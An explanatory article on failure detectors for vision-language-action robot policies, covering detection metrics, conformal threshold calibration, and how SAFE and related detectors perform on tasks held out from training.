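# How well failure detectors for vision-language-action robot policies work on tasks they were not trained on

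## What does a failure detector promise, and why does a new task weaken the promise?

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into motor actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that works from camera images and an instruction in words, and one VLA can carry out many tasks. A failure detector is a much smaller program that runs beside the policy and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing, so that the robot can stop, back up or call a person. Since 2025, researchers have trained single detectors meant to work on any task the policy receives, including tasks the detector was not trained on. These detectors' published scores are easy to misread without some vocabulary and one piece of statistics.

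### One instruction, one score, one alarm

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) gave 13 instructions to a robot arm running a VLA called π0-FAST. One was "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". At every planning step, the policy takes in the camera images, the instruction and the current state of the arm, and outputs a short sequence of actions. The arm executes the first few, and the policy plans again. A rollout is one recorded attempt at one task. For this task, a rollout succeeds if the lid ends up on the pot and fails otherwise. Every rollout of this task ran for 400 timesteps, whatever happened in it.

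At each step of the rollout, the detector outputs a failure score, a number that is higher when failure is more likely. SAFE, the detector from Gu and colleagues, computes this score from the VLA's internal activations, the long vectors of numbers that the model computes while producing an action. Other detectors compare successive action plans or measure how unusual an observation is. When the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. In some simulated rollouts that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the gripper misses the object, the arm continues to the placing motion anyway, and the score crosses the threshold.

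A failure score of 0.7 can be interpreted only by comparing it with a threshold or with the scores of other rollouts, because the score is not necessarily a probability. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* when they define the score for their detector, VLA-TuG. One version of SAFE, for example, adds up its outputs over the steps, so its score only rises and can go well above 1.

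### Why one detector for every task

Most earlier detectors handled one task each. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied policies that each did a single job, such as folding a towel or wiping up a spill, and calibrated the detector on successes at that job. This is sensible for a robot that only folds towels.

Collecting rollouts to build a detector for each task becomes impractical once users can type in new instructions. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of their 13 real-robot tasks, or 780 rollouts in all. Monitoring a fourteenth task to the same standard would require 60 more before the detector could be built. Real rollouts take up people's time, and Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for testing on about 50 per hardware task, compared with as many as 2,000 in simulation. Detectors are also needed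 most on new tasks, where policies tend to fail more often. Gu and colleagues cite evaluations in which VLAs succeeded 80–90% of the time on tasks from their own training and 30–60% of the time on others.

That last comparison concerns what the policy has trained on. The rest of the literature on detectors uses "seen" and "unseen" to describe the detector's data instead. A task is seen if researchers used its rollouts to train or calibrate the detector, and unseen, or held-out, if they did not. The policy itself may have trained extensively on an unseen task. In their simulated experiments on LIBERO, a standard collection of robot manipulation tasks, Gu and colleagues used VLAs already fine-tuned on LIBERO and withheld 3 of 10 tasks from the detector only.

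### Five measures from ten rollouts

The table below lists ten invented rollouts of the lid task, five successes and five failures. The threshold is 0.65. The third column gives each rollout's highest score, because a single step above the threshold raises the alarm. A success that scores 0.1 for 399 steps and 0.7 for one step therefore counts as a false alarm.

| Rollout | Outcome | Maximum score | Time of first alarm (share of the rollout) |
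|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.15 | none |
| B | success | 0.22 | none |
| C | success | 0.34 | none |
| D | success | 0.48 | none |
| E | success | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| F | failure | 0.40 | none |
| G | failure | 0.52 | none |
| H | failure | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| I | failure | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| J | failure | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The false-alarm rate, which papers call the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm at any step. Only one of the five successful rollouts, E, has an alarm, so the rate is 20%. The detection rate, which papers call the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm. Three of the five failed rollouts, H, I and J, have one, so the rate is 60%.

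Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate with the share of successes that pass without an alarm, which here gives (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%. It is a fairer measure than the share of correct verdicts because successes and failures usually differ in number. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a VLA called π0 succeeded in 85.2% of its LIBERO rollouts. A detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 85.2% of those rollouts but have a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it would miss every failure.

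Gu and colleagues define average detection time as the fraction of the rollout completed when the first alarm comes, averaged over the failed rollouts, with a missed failure counting as 1. For the table, that is (1 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.74, or step 296 of 400. This average reflects both late alarms and missed failures. For the three failures that the detector caught, it is 0.57. Detection time is also measured from the start of the rollout, not from the moment when things went wrong, so an alarm at 0.50 may come well before or well after the gripper drops the lid.

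All four of these numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.50 catches G as well, without adding a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.35 catches every failure, but D joins E as a false alarm. ROC-AUC, the most common headline score, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a random failed rollout has a higher maximum score than a random successful one. The five failures and five successes in the table form 25 pairs. F outscores three successes, G and H outscore four each, and I and J outscore all five, so the failure scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, for a ROC-AUC of 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

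ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to all ten leaves it at 84%. But a robot in a kitchen needs a threshold fixed in advance, because it can't detect a failure from the order alone.

### Setting the threshold

The usual tool for this is conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a ranking of past scores into a guarantee about the next one. In the simplest version, the max-conformal rule, the researcher collects *n* successful rollouts that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set, and notes the maximum score of each. The researcher then picks a target false-alarm rate α, computes

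*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and takes the *k*-th smallest maximum as the threshold.

With *n* = 80 and α = 20%, the product is 81 × 0.8 = 64.8, so *k* = 65. If the 80 maxima are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.80, the 65th smallest is 0.65, the threshold in the table above. Eighty is a realistic size because the calibration sets in Podolinsky and colleagues' largest simulated experiment contain 66 to 90 successes.

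If nothing distinguishes a new success from the 80 calibration successes, it is equally likely to take any of the 81 places when all of them are ranked by maximum score. It causes a false alarm only if it scores above the 65th calibration score, which puts it in one of the top 16 places. The chance of that is 16/81, or 19.8%. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new success. Using the 64th score instead, because 64 is 80% of 80, would raise the chance to 17/81, or 21.0%, slightly above the 20% target.

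*The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) gives the general formula. For scores without ties, the chance of a false alarm is (*n* + 1)α rounded down to a whole number, divided by *n* + 1. This chance never exceeds α and is less than 1/(*n* + 1) below it. The formula doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution, and it holds even for a poor detector.

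A small calibration set limits how low the target can be. If *k* is larger than *n*, there is no *k*-th smallest score, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the detector never raises an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run on their real robot. With 13 successes, a 5% target would need the 14th smallest of 13 scores. The lowest target that gives a finite threshold is then 1/14, about 7%.

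### A threshold that moves with the rollout

A constant threshold ignores useful information when scores normally change during a task. If a detector adds up its outputs, a score of 5 may be normal at the end of a successful rollout but indicate failure near the start. A functional conformal band replaces the constant threshold with a curve equal to the mean score of successful rollouts at each step plus a width. Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed the method for curves of any kind, and Xu and colleagues applied it to robot failures.

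The construction splits the calibration successes into two groups:

1. From the score curves of one group, compute the mean curve μ(*t*) and a local spread *s*(*t*), which is large at steps where successes ordinarily differ a lot from one another. Diquigiovanni and colleagues recommend a spread that ignores the most extreme curves, and Gu and colleagues adopted that version for SAFE.
2. For each curve in the other group, find its largest deviation from μ(*t*) over the whole rollout, in units of *s*(*t*). This leaves one number per rollout.
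3. Rank those numbers and pick one by the same kind of rule as before. Call it *h*.
4. Set the threshold at step *t* to μ(*t*) + *h* × *s*(*t*).

The original band also has a lower edge, but failure detectors keep only the upper one because a low failure score is no cause for alarm. Suppose *h* is 2 and the scores of successful runs average 0.10 at step 100, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.30 at step 300, with a spread of 0.10. The threshold is then 0.20 at step 100 and 0.50 at step 300, so a score of 0.35 triggers an alarm at step 100 but not at step 300. With a constant threshold of 0.65, it would not trigger an alarm at either step.

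Step 2 considers the whole curve at once because setting a separate threshold at each step can cause too many false alarms. If 95% of successes stayed below the threshold at each step and the scores were independent, 99.4% of successes would cross it at least once in 100 steps. Scores at neighbouring steps are strongly dependent, so the real figure would be lower, but Diquigiovanni and colleagues warn that the coverage of bands built step by step can fall far below the intended level. Ranking the curves by their largest deviation avoids this problem, but only part of the calibration set is used for the ranking. With 80 successes split in half, the guarantee is based on 40.

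### What the guarantee covers

The promise is the same for both kinds of threshold. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration successes, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, on average over calibration sets. The promise does not cover failed rollouts, successful rollouts that are not exchangeable with the calibration successes, or the false alarm rate for any particular calibration set.

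The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so α does not bound the false-alarm rate for any particular set of 80 rollouts. If successes are independent draws from one source, the long-run false-alarm rate of a max-conformal threshold in the example varies between calibration sets around a mean of 19.8%, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. Two laboratories could both follow the procedure correctly and get rates of 15% and 24%.

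The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If a detector is calibrated to a 20% false-alarm rate on successes pooled equally from eight seen tasks, the guarantee holds when every task has a rate of 20%, but also when seven have rates of about 16% and the eighth has a rate of 50%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) cites earlier proofs that no method can give such a guarantee separately for every possible input when the data may follow any continuous distribution. A separate guarantee for each of a few known tasks is possible, but it requires calibration successes from each of them, and a held-out task has none by definition.

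The guarantee also covers only successes, so it doesn't limit how many failures a detector misses, as Podolinsky and colleagues note of the max-conformal rule. For example, a detector could ignore the robot and draw a random number at the start of each rollout. If it is calibrated on 80 successes, it will raise false alarms on 16/81 of new successes, as the theory requires. It will also raise alarms on only 16/81 of failures, and so miss about four in five. Podolinsky and colleagues use a different calibration method, Learn-then-Test, to put a lower bound on the detection rate as well.

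Even with a 20% false-alarm target, the share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often the policy fails and on the detection rate, and the conformal threshold controls neither. Suppose the detector from the table, with its 60% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate, monitors 1,000 rollouts of a policy that succeeds 85.2% of the time. It raises about 89 alarms on the 148 failures and about 170 on the 852 successes, so roughly one alarm in three is genuine. Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band one can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which a reader could easily mistake for a claim that 80% of alarms are genuine when α is 20%.

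### What changes on a new task

Rollouts are exchangeable when their order carries no information. This condition is weaker than independence, but the queue argument needs it because the new rollout must be equally likely to take any place in the queue. Researchers ensure exchangeability when they shuffle the rollouts of seen tasks and split them into a calibration set and a test set. It generally fails when the calibration successes come from putting lids on pots and closing drawers, and the new success comes from unfolding a cloth. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that scores on unseen tasks may come from a different distribution than the calibration scores, and Podolinsky and colleagues state that on unseen tasks any such guarantee holds only as far as experiments confirm it.

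In the earlier example, the 80 calibration successes had maxima from 0.01 to 0.80, and the threshold was 0.65. Suppose unfolding the cloth is a held-out task, and successes on it look slightly unusual, so the detector scores each one 0.20 higher than a comparable success on a seen task. Eighty successes on the cloth would then have maxima from 0.21 to 1.00, and 35 of them would exceed 0.65. The false-alarm rate would be 44%, more than double the target, even though the robot succeeded every time and the calibration was done correctly.

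The usual metrics can miss this entirely. If the scores of all ten rollouts in the table rose by 0.20, failures included, ROC-AUC would stay at 84% because their order would not change. (The rule allows scores above 1.) At the old threshold, D would join E as a false alarm, raising the false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%. Failure G would also trip the alarm, raising the detection rate from 60% to 80%. Balanced accuracy would still be 70%, now calculated as (80% + 60%) / 2. A paper that reported only these two metrics on this held-out task would make the detector appear to have carried over perfectly, even though it raised twice as many false alarms.

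Scores can also fall on a new task. If all ten drop by 0.15, no success raises an alarm, so the false-alarm rate stays well below its target. But only I and J still cross the threshold, and the detection rate drops to 40%. A false-alarm rate below its target on new tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that the detector is working well. If the scores don't change on the new task, the guarantee still holds in practice, because the queue argument is about the scores, not the objects on the table.

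There are two ordinary reasons to expect scores to be higher on a new task. The first is that the new task may take longer. Gu and colleagues allowed 200 timesteps for closing a drawer and 500 for unfolding a cloth. A detector that adds up its outputs will, at the same output per step, finish the longer task with a score two and a half times as high. Even a detector that doesn't add up its outputs has more chances to produce one high value. The second reason is that the detector has already been trained on the calibration tasks. In SAFE, the calibration rollouts are new to the detector, but they come from tasks it trained on, and training explicitly pushed down the scores of successes on those tasks. It did not do this for successes on held-out tasks. Choosing the held-out tasks at random, as Gu and colleagues did, does not remove this problem.

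Xu and colleagues found an effect similar to the toy example when they changed the scene rather than the task. They calibrated thresholds on a robot folding a flat red towel, then tested it with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula nearby. In a spill-wiping task, they replaced the white and grey towels of the training data with a green one. With thresholds from the original scene, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including successes. Successful rollouts in the changed scenes were often slow or jittery, and they got higher scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable when the robot barely succeeds, but it also shows that the false-alarm rate depends on how success is defined. A scene change weakens the guarantee only if it affects the scores of successful rollouts. When they moved the camera up by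 10 centimetres partway through rollouts in simulation, the original thresholds still worked well.

Detectors do seem to exceed their target false-alarm rate when whole tasks are held out. Across 14 simulated runs with a max-conformal threshold and a 20% target, Podolinsky and colleagues measured an average false-alarm rate of 19.2% on seen tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones.

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on successes from the new task, as Xu and colleagues did for their changed scenes. Four successes are enough for a 20% false-alarm target, since *k* is then 4 and the threshold is the highest of the four scores. But the long-run false-alarm rate of a threshold set from four rollouts has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a guarantee that holds only on average would mean little to any one user. To collect 80 successes, a policy that succeeds 30–60% of the time on new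 tasks would need roughly 130 to 270 attempts, all without a calibrated monitor, and the task would then no longer be held out.

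## How well did the first multitask detector, SAFE, do on unseen tasks?

SAFE did nearly as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones in simulation, but much worse on unseen tasks with a real robot arm. Averaged over four simulated settings, its SAFE-MLP version had a ROC-AUC of 81.4% on seen tasks and 78.0% on unseen tasks. On the real arm, the same version's ROC-AUC fell from 86.8% on seen tasks to 64.2% on unseen tasks.

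### Two earlier detectors

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC, a detector that compares successive action plans where they overlap. If a policy plans ten actions, executes five and then plans ten more, the last five actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. A policy that is performing well should produce roughly the same actions for those moments both times. Many policies generate plans partly at random, so a single disagreement may mean little. STAC therefore samples many plans at every planning step, 256 in the paper's experiments. Its failure score is the statistical distance between the old and new samples over the overlap. Computing this score requires no training on rollouts.

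FAIL-Detect, the detector that Xu and colleagues tested on towel folding and other single jobs, looks for unfamiliar inputs instead. It learns from successful rollouts what observations and planned actions normally look like, then scores each new step by how unusual it is. RND and LogpZO were two of the better scores in their tests. RND trains a small network to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on data like the training data and poor elsewhere, so the copying error can serve as a failure score. LogpZO fits a probability model to the data and gives high scores to improbable inputs.

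Unfamiliarity is a weaker sign of trouble for a VLA, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when it is going well. STAC avoids that problem but needs extra computation. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten plans instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower on a single graphics card. They judged this too slow for a real robot, even though ten plans is far fewer than 256.

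### How SAFE computes its score

SAFE takes its input from the last layer of the VLA. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate actions as a string of discrete tokens, as a language model generates words, and the last layer produces one vector per token. π0 instead starts from random noise and refines a whole plan of actions over several passes, so the last layer produces one vector per action in each pass.

The detector takes one vector per planning step, so Gu and colleagues tried combining these vectors by taking the first, the last, the average, or the first and last joined together. In simulation, they kept whichever option gave the best ROC-AUC on seen tasks. On the real robot, they used the average.

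SAFE has two versions, which turn the pooled vectors into a failure score in different ways. SAFE-MLP uses a simple two-layer neural network (a multilayer perceptron). At each step, it takes in only the current vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The failure score *s*ₜ is the sum of all outputs up to step *t*, so it lies between 0 and *t*. SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network, which updates a memory at each step. Its score depends on the whole history, stays between 0 and 1, and can fall after rising.

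The training loss for SAFE-MLP is the sum of *s*ₜ over all steps if the rollout succeeded, and the sum of (*t* − *s*ₜ) if it failed. Suppose the network outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 over three steps, so the running totals *s*ₜ are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4. For a success, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 2.1. For a failure, it is 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.9. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 throughout successes and towards 1 throughout failures. Earlier outputs affect the loss more because each output is included in every later total. Here, the first counts three times and the last counts once.

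SAFE-LSTM is trained with binary cross-entropy, which adds −log *s*ₜ to the loss at each step of a failed rollout and −log(1 − *s*ₜ) at each step of a successful one. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 in a failure and 2.30 in a success, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For both versions, Gu and colleagues gave more weight to whichever outcome was rarer. Both networks are much smaller than the policy. Training typically takes less than a minute, and scoring a step adds less than a millisecond.

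Both losses use a single label for the whole rollout. If the gripper drops the lid three-quarters of the way through, every step before the drop also counts as failure in training. This means nobody has to watch the videos and mark when things went wrong, and it may also help SAFE raise alarms early. But it trains the detector to use anything that goes along with eventual failure, including signs that have nothing to do with the robot's mistake. For example, if one seen task fails much more often than the others, the detector can lower its loss by recognising that task, which would not help it on a new one.

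### The test tasks

The simulated LIBERO experiments used the LIBERO-10 suite, which has ten long tasks with varied objects and instructions. Three policies (OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0) each attempted every task 50 times. Gu and colleagues held out three tasks, which gave 150 unseen rollouts per policy. They trained the detector on 60% of the other 350 rollouts and used the remaining 40% to evaluate it on seen tasks.

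The fourth simulated setting was SimplerEnv, which imitates the scenes where demonstrations were recorded on two real robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX. The policy was a public reproduction of π0, with a separate model for each robot. Gu and colleagues used four tasks per robot, with 100 rollouts per task, and held out one task per robot. They left out a task of picking up a Coke can because the policy succeeded in 98% of its attempts. Because the two models have different internal vectors, each needed its own detector, and the reported score is the average over the two robots.

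In the real-robot test, π0-FAST controlled a Franka arm on 13 tasks. Gu and colleagues held out three of the tasks, which made up 180 of the 780 rollouts. They used the policy as trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations, without training it further on their own tasks. They collected equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, so recognising the task would not have helped the detector much here.

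LIBERO's simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run to the time limit, so a detector could separate the two perfectly by counting steps. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing ROC-AUC. In this evaluation, SAFE can therefore detect a failure that begins after the cut only from earlier signs of it.

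### Seen and unseen scores

The table below gives ROC-AUC in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated runs after the ± signs. Each run held out a different random set of tasks. The real-robot results come from five runs.

| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 ± 2.4 | 73.5 ± 5.4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.5 ± 5.6 |
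| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 5.7 | 93.0 ± 2.6 | 84.5 ± 7.3 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 ± 7.4 | 73.3 ± 11.9 | 77.0 ± 5.3 | 71.1 ± 6.9 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 89.5 ± 4.5 | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 88.9 ± 6.3 | 80.1 ± 10.5 |
| Average of the four simulated settings | 81.4 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 86.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 5.9 | 77.3 ± 5.8 | 58.7 ± 4.4 |

In simulation, SAFE-MLP scored an average of 3.4 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, but the drop was larger in the settings where it did best on seen tasks. It scored about 90% on seen tasks with π0-FAST and on SimplerEnv, and dropped 9.6 and 4.7 points respectively on unseen ones. With OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO, it scored only about 73% on seen tasks, and its score barely changed on unseen ones.

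The LIBERO scores may be low partly because some failures involve no visible mistake. Gu and colleagues had people mark the moment of failure in each failed rollout. In some settings, many of these rollouts looked fine to the annotators until time ran out, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such failures are hard for any detector to catch.

The gap between seen and unseen tasks was widest on the real arm. SAFE-MLP scored 36.8 points above guessing on seen tasks and 14.2 points above on unseen ones, so its lead shrank by more than 60%, even though the robot, policy and laboratory stayed the same. SAFE-LSTM scored less than 9 points above guessing on unseen tasks.

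SAFE's false-alarm rate also exceeded its target on unseen tasks in three of the five settings.

### What simpler methods scored

Gu and colleagues ran 17 comparison methods on the same kinds of rollouts. For SAFE and each of these methods, they chose settings by ROC-AUC on seen tasks, which may slightly inflate every method's seen-task score.

The closest competitors measure distances between the same internal vectors that SAFE uses. They store every vector from the training rollouts in one of two sets, successes and failures. The failure score is the current vector's distance to the successes minus its distance to the failures, so a vector 5 units from the successes and 2 from the failures scores 3. Two of these methods average the distance to the nearest few vectors in each set. One uses ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and the other uses cosine distance, which depends only on the vectors'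 directions. A third method uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the centre of a set relative to the set's spread in that direction.

The next table compares SAFE with these distance methods and several others. Some methods cannot run with every policy, so the simulation figures average all four settings unless the table lists fewer. STAC, for instance, needs plans that overlap, so it cannot run with OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time.

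| Method | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real arm, seen | Real arm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Cosine distance | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 80.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.4 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| LogpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| RND | 74.6 | 65.9 | 62.0 | 45.8 |
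| Variance of sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 | not run | not run |
| STAC (3 settings) | 63.5 | 65.1 | not run | not run |
| STAC-Single (3 settings) | 74.2 | 73.7 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| Least likely token (2 settings) | 55.8 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 48.6 |

On seen tasks in simulation, looking up the nearest stored vectors by cosine distance works about as well as training SAFE-MLP (81.3% against 81.4%). SAFE-MLP does better on unseen tasks, where the distance methods score 7 to 13 points lower than on seen ones. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the trained network extracting more abstract information from the vectors. The averages fit that explanation, but more than two-thirds of the Mahalanobis distance method's loss comes from one setting, SimplerEnv, where it fell from 88.4% to 52.8%. The unseen-task score there had a standard deviation of 32 points, so it depended heavily on which task was held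 out.

RND and LogpZO, the novelty detectors from Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect, each lost nearly 9 points in simulation. Gu and colleagues had changed both detectors to take the policy's internal vectors as input. They also trained a second model on failures and subtracted one model's score from the other's, as in the distance methods. The results are therefore weak evidence of how FAIL-Detect would do in its original form, which learns only from successes.

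Methods that fit nothing to the rollouts show the smallest drop in score on unseen tasks, because they learned nothing about the seen ones. One samples several plans at a single moment and adds up the variances of the action components, on the theory that an uncertain policy will propose scattered actions. It scored 71.3% on seen tasks and 70.8% on unseen ones. STAC-Single, a form of STAC that needs less computation and compares one old plan with one new plan, also lost about half a point. The variance method scores about 10 points below SAFE-MLP on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks it beats the Mahalanobis and Euclidean methods, which store hundreds of labelled rollouts.

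The choice of tasks can also shift scores by several points. Another method in this group uses the probability of the least likely token in the policy's output. Its average rose from 55.8% on seen tasks to 61.6% on unseen ones in the two settings where it applies. It learned nothing from the seen tasks, so the rise must come from how the rollouts were divided between the two groups. The same cause could explain a gain or loss of a few points in any single setting.

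Most of SAFE's loss on the real arm probably occurred because the vectors that mark failure on one real task do not mark it as well on another, rather than because the held-out tasks were harder. STAC-Single and four measures based on token probabilities lost between 4 and 7 points there, so the held-out tasks may have been somewhat harder, although most of these methods were so close to guessing that small shifts are difficult to interpret. SAFE-MLP, which is a trained network, lost 22.6 points, and the three distance methods in the table, which look up stored vectors, lost between 20 and 22. These similar losses suggest that the problem is in the vectors rather than in the trained network.

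STAC-Single did worse than guessing on the real arm, scoring 38.0% on unseen tasks. Successful rollouts usually had less consistent plans than failed ones. One possible reason is that some policies freeze when they fail, and a frozen policy may keep producing the same plan.

### Where another method beat SAFE

Even in simulation, SAFE did not always score best. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, STAC had the highest score on unseen tasks, 85.3%, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-LSTM and 80.4% for SAFE-MLP. Cosine distance also scored slightly higher than SAFE-LSTM, at 84.6%, and eight of the comparison methods beat SAFE-MLP. STAC's score came from 10 sampled plans per step, rather than the 256 that Agia and colleagues used. But STAC scored 47.9% for π0 on LIBERO, slightly worse than guessing, so users would need to know which policies it suits before relying on it.

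For π0 on LIBERO, the best score on unseen tasks was 75.2%, from a method that uses only the variance of the gripper commands. The variance of the whole action also scored 75.2%, Mahalanobis distance scored 74.3%, and SAFE-MLP scored 73.3%. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP scored highest, but SAFE-LSTM scored below both Euclidean and cosine distance.

Gu and colleagues report that SAFE beat the best comparison method by an average of 4–5% on unseen simulated tasks. In percentage points, SAFE-MLP led cosine distance by 4.1 and SAFE-LSTM led it by 3.1. Most of SAFE-MLP's lead comes from SimplerEnv, where it scored 84.8% and cosine distance scored 71.3%. Across the three LIBERO settings, SAFE-MLP averaged 75.7% and cosine distance averaged 74.8%. The SimplerEnv result is encouraging, but each detector there was tested on only one unseen task at a time.

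The LIBERO margins understate SAFE's practical value. Several of the methods that beat it for π0 and π0-FAST need repeated sampling, which SAFE does not. No comparison method stayed close to SAFE's performance in all five settings.

### The "failure zone"

To explain why one detector can work on many tasks, Gu and colleagues start from a plot of the policy's internal vectors. They made it with t-SNE, a technique that maps long vectors to points on a flat plot so that similar ones tend to sit close together. t-SNE received no information about success or failure, and they coloured the points by outcome afterwards. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, vectors from successful rollouts spread out by task, while vectors from failing rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region. The project page for *SAFE* calls this region the failure zone and gives it as the motivation for the detector. The conference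 slides show a rollout in which the robot drops a pot and the policy's vectors move into the zone.

When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its actions usually become unstable, and the arm swings into odd positions outside the camera's view. The policy may well process these states similarly whatever the instruction was, which would explain the zone. π0 has a similar zone on LIBERO. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake mid-task instead, and its failures form many small clusters scattered across the plot.

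On the real Franka arm, the plot shows no clear separation between successes and failures. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had no common meaning for the vectors to reflect. They offer this hypothesis to explain why no method exceeded about 64% on unseen tasks there, but they did not test it, for example by training on a more uniform group of real tasks.

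The seen-task scores fit only part of this explanation. SAFE-MLP reached 86.8% on seen real tasks, so the vectors do contain information about failure that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. Diversity could explain why that information fails to transfer, but not why the plot looks mixed. A visible zone also doesn't predict transfer very well in the other settings. SAFE-MLP's score didn't drop on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, which has no single zone, but it dropped 9.6 points with π0-FAST on LIBERO, which has the clearest one.

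The LIBERO policies had been trained on LIBERO, whereas the Franka policy had not been fine-tuned on the 13 real tasks. This difference could also have made the real failures more varied, and the experiments cannot separate its effect from that of task diversity.

The *SAFE* abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings describes the policies' knowledge of success and failure as "generic across different tasks". The simulated results moderately support this, but on the Franka arm, most of what the detector learned was specific to its training tasks.

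### A second real robot

In the first version of Gu and colleagues' paper, the only real robot was a Franka arm. By the time of the conference, they had added OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, which appears in the slides, and the rollouts from both arms can be downloaded from the code page for *SAFE*. An unsigned online summary of *SAFE* gives a ROC-AUC of 88.42% on unseen WidowX tasks. Its simulation averages for SAFE-MLP and its Franka score match the first version, but it lists π0-FAST's LIBERO scores under π0, so the WidowX figure needs checking against the released rollouts. If the figure is right, SAFE's score on unseen real tasks ranges from 64% on the Franka to 88% on the WidowX, depending on the arm, the policy and the tasks, and the Franka result is a poor guide to real robots in general.

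## Have later detectors trained on failures done better on unseen tasks?

Three detectors from 2026, called Hide-and-Seek, ActProbe and FailureSpot, beat SAFE on unseen tasks in 11 of the 12 comparisons their own developers reported. In those 11, the new detector scored 0.7 to 14.8 percentage points higher than the better of SAFE's two versions. Like SAFE, all three learn from failed rollouts as well as successful ones. None of the three papers uses the Franka rollouts on which SAFE-MLP scored only 64.2%, so they don't show whether a newer detector would do better there.

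### Finding the failure inside a failed rollout

Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that SAFE teaches its detector to mistake normal behaviour for failure by labelling every step of a failed rollout as failure. When they plotted the internal vectors of OpenVLA and π0, steps from successful and failed rollouts overlapped heavily. After they relabelled the steps before each failure as normal, the normal and failure steps separated much more clearly.

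Hide-and-Seek has only whole-rollout labels to learn from, as SAFE does, so it has to find the moment of failure itself. The detector averages the policy's internal vectors over windows of a few steps and passes them to an LSTM, which outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. Training pairs a failed rollout with a successful one and compares their highest scores. The loss for the pair is

max(0, *m* − *F* + *S*),

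where *F* is the highest score in the failed rollout, *S* is the highest score in the successful one, and *m* is a margin, which Park and colleagues set to 1. If *F* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.3, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero only when *F* is 1 and *S* is 0. The other steps don't enter the formula, so the detector can give the normal part of a failed rollout a low score without any penalty. The loss also suits the way alarms work, since one step above the threshold is enough to raise one.

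A second loss shapes the scores in the rest of the failed rollout. It uses the sharpest rise in the score as an estimate of when the failure began, and penalizes the detector unless the average score from that point on exceeds the average before it by a second margin. For example, if the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the sharpest rise comes at the fourth step. The average is 0.2 before that step and 0.5 from it onward, so with a margin of 0.5 the loss is 0.2. This loss is added only after 50 passes through the data, because the sharpest rise is a poor estimate until the detector has trained on the first loss.

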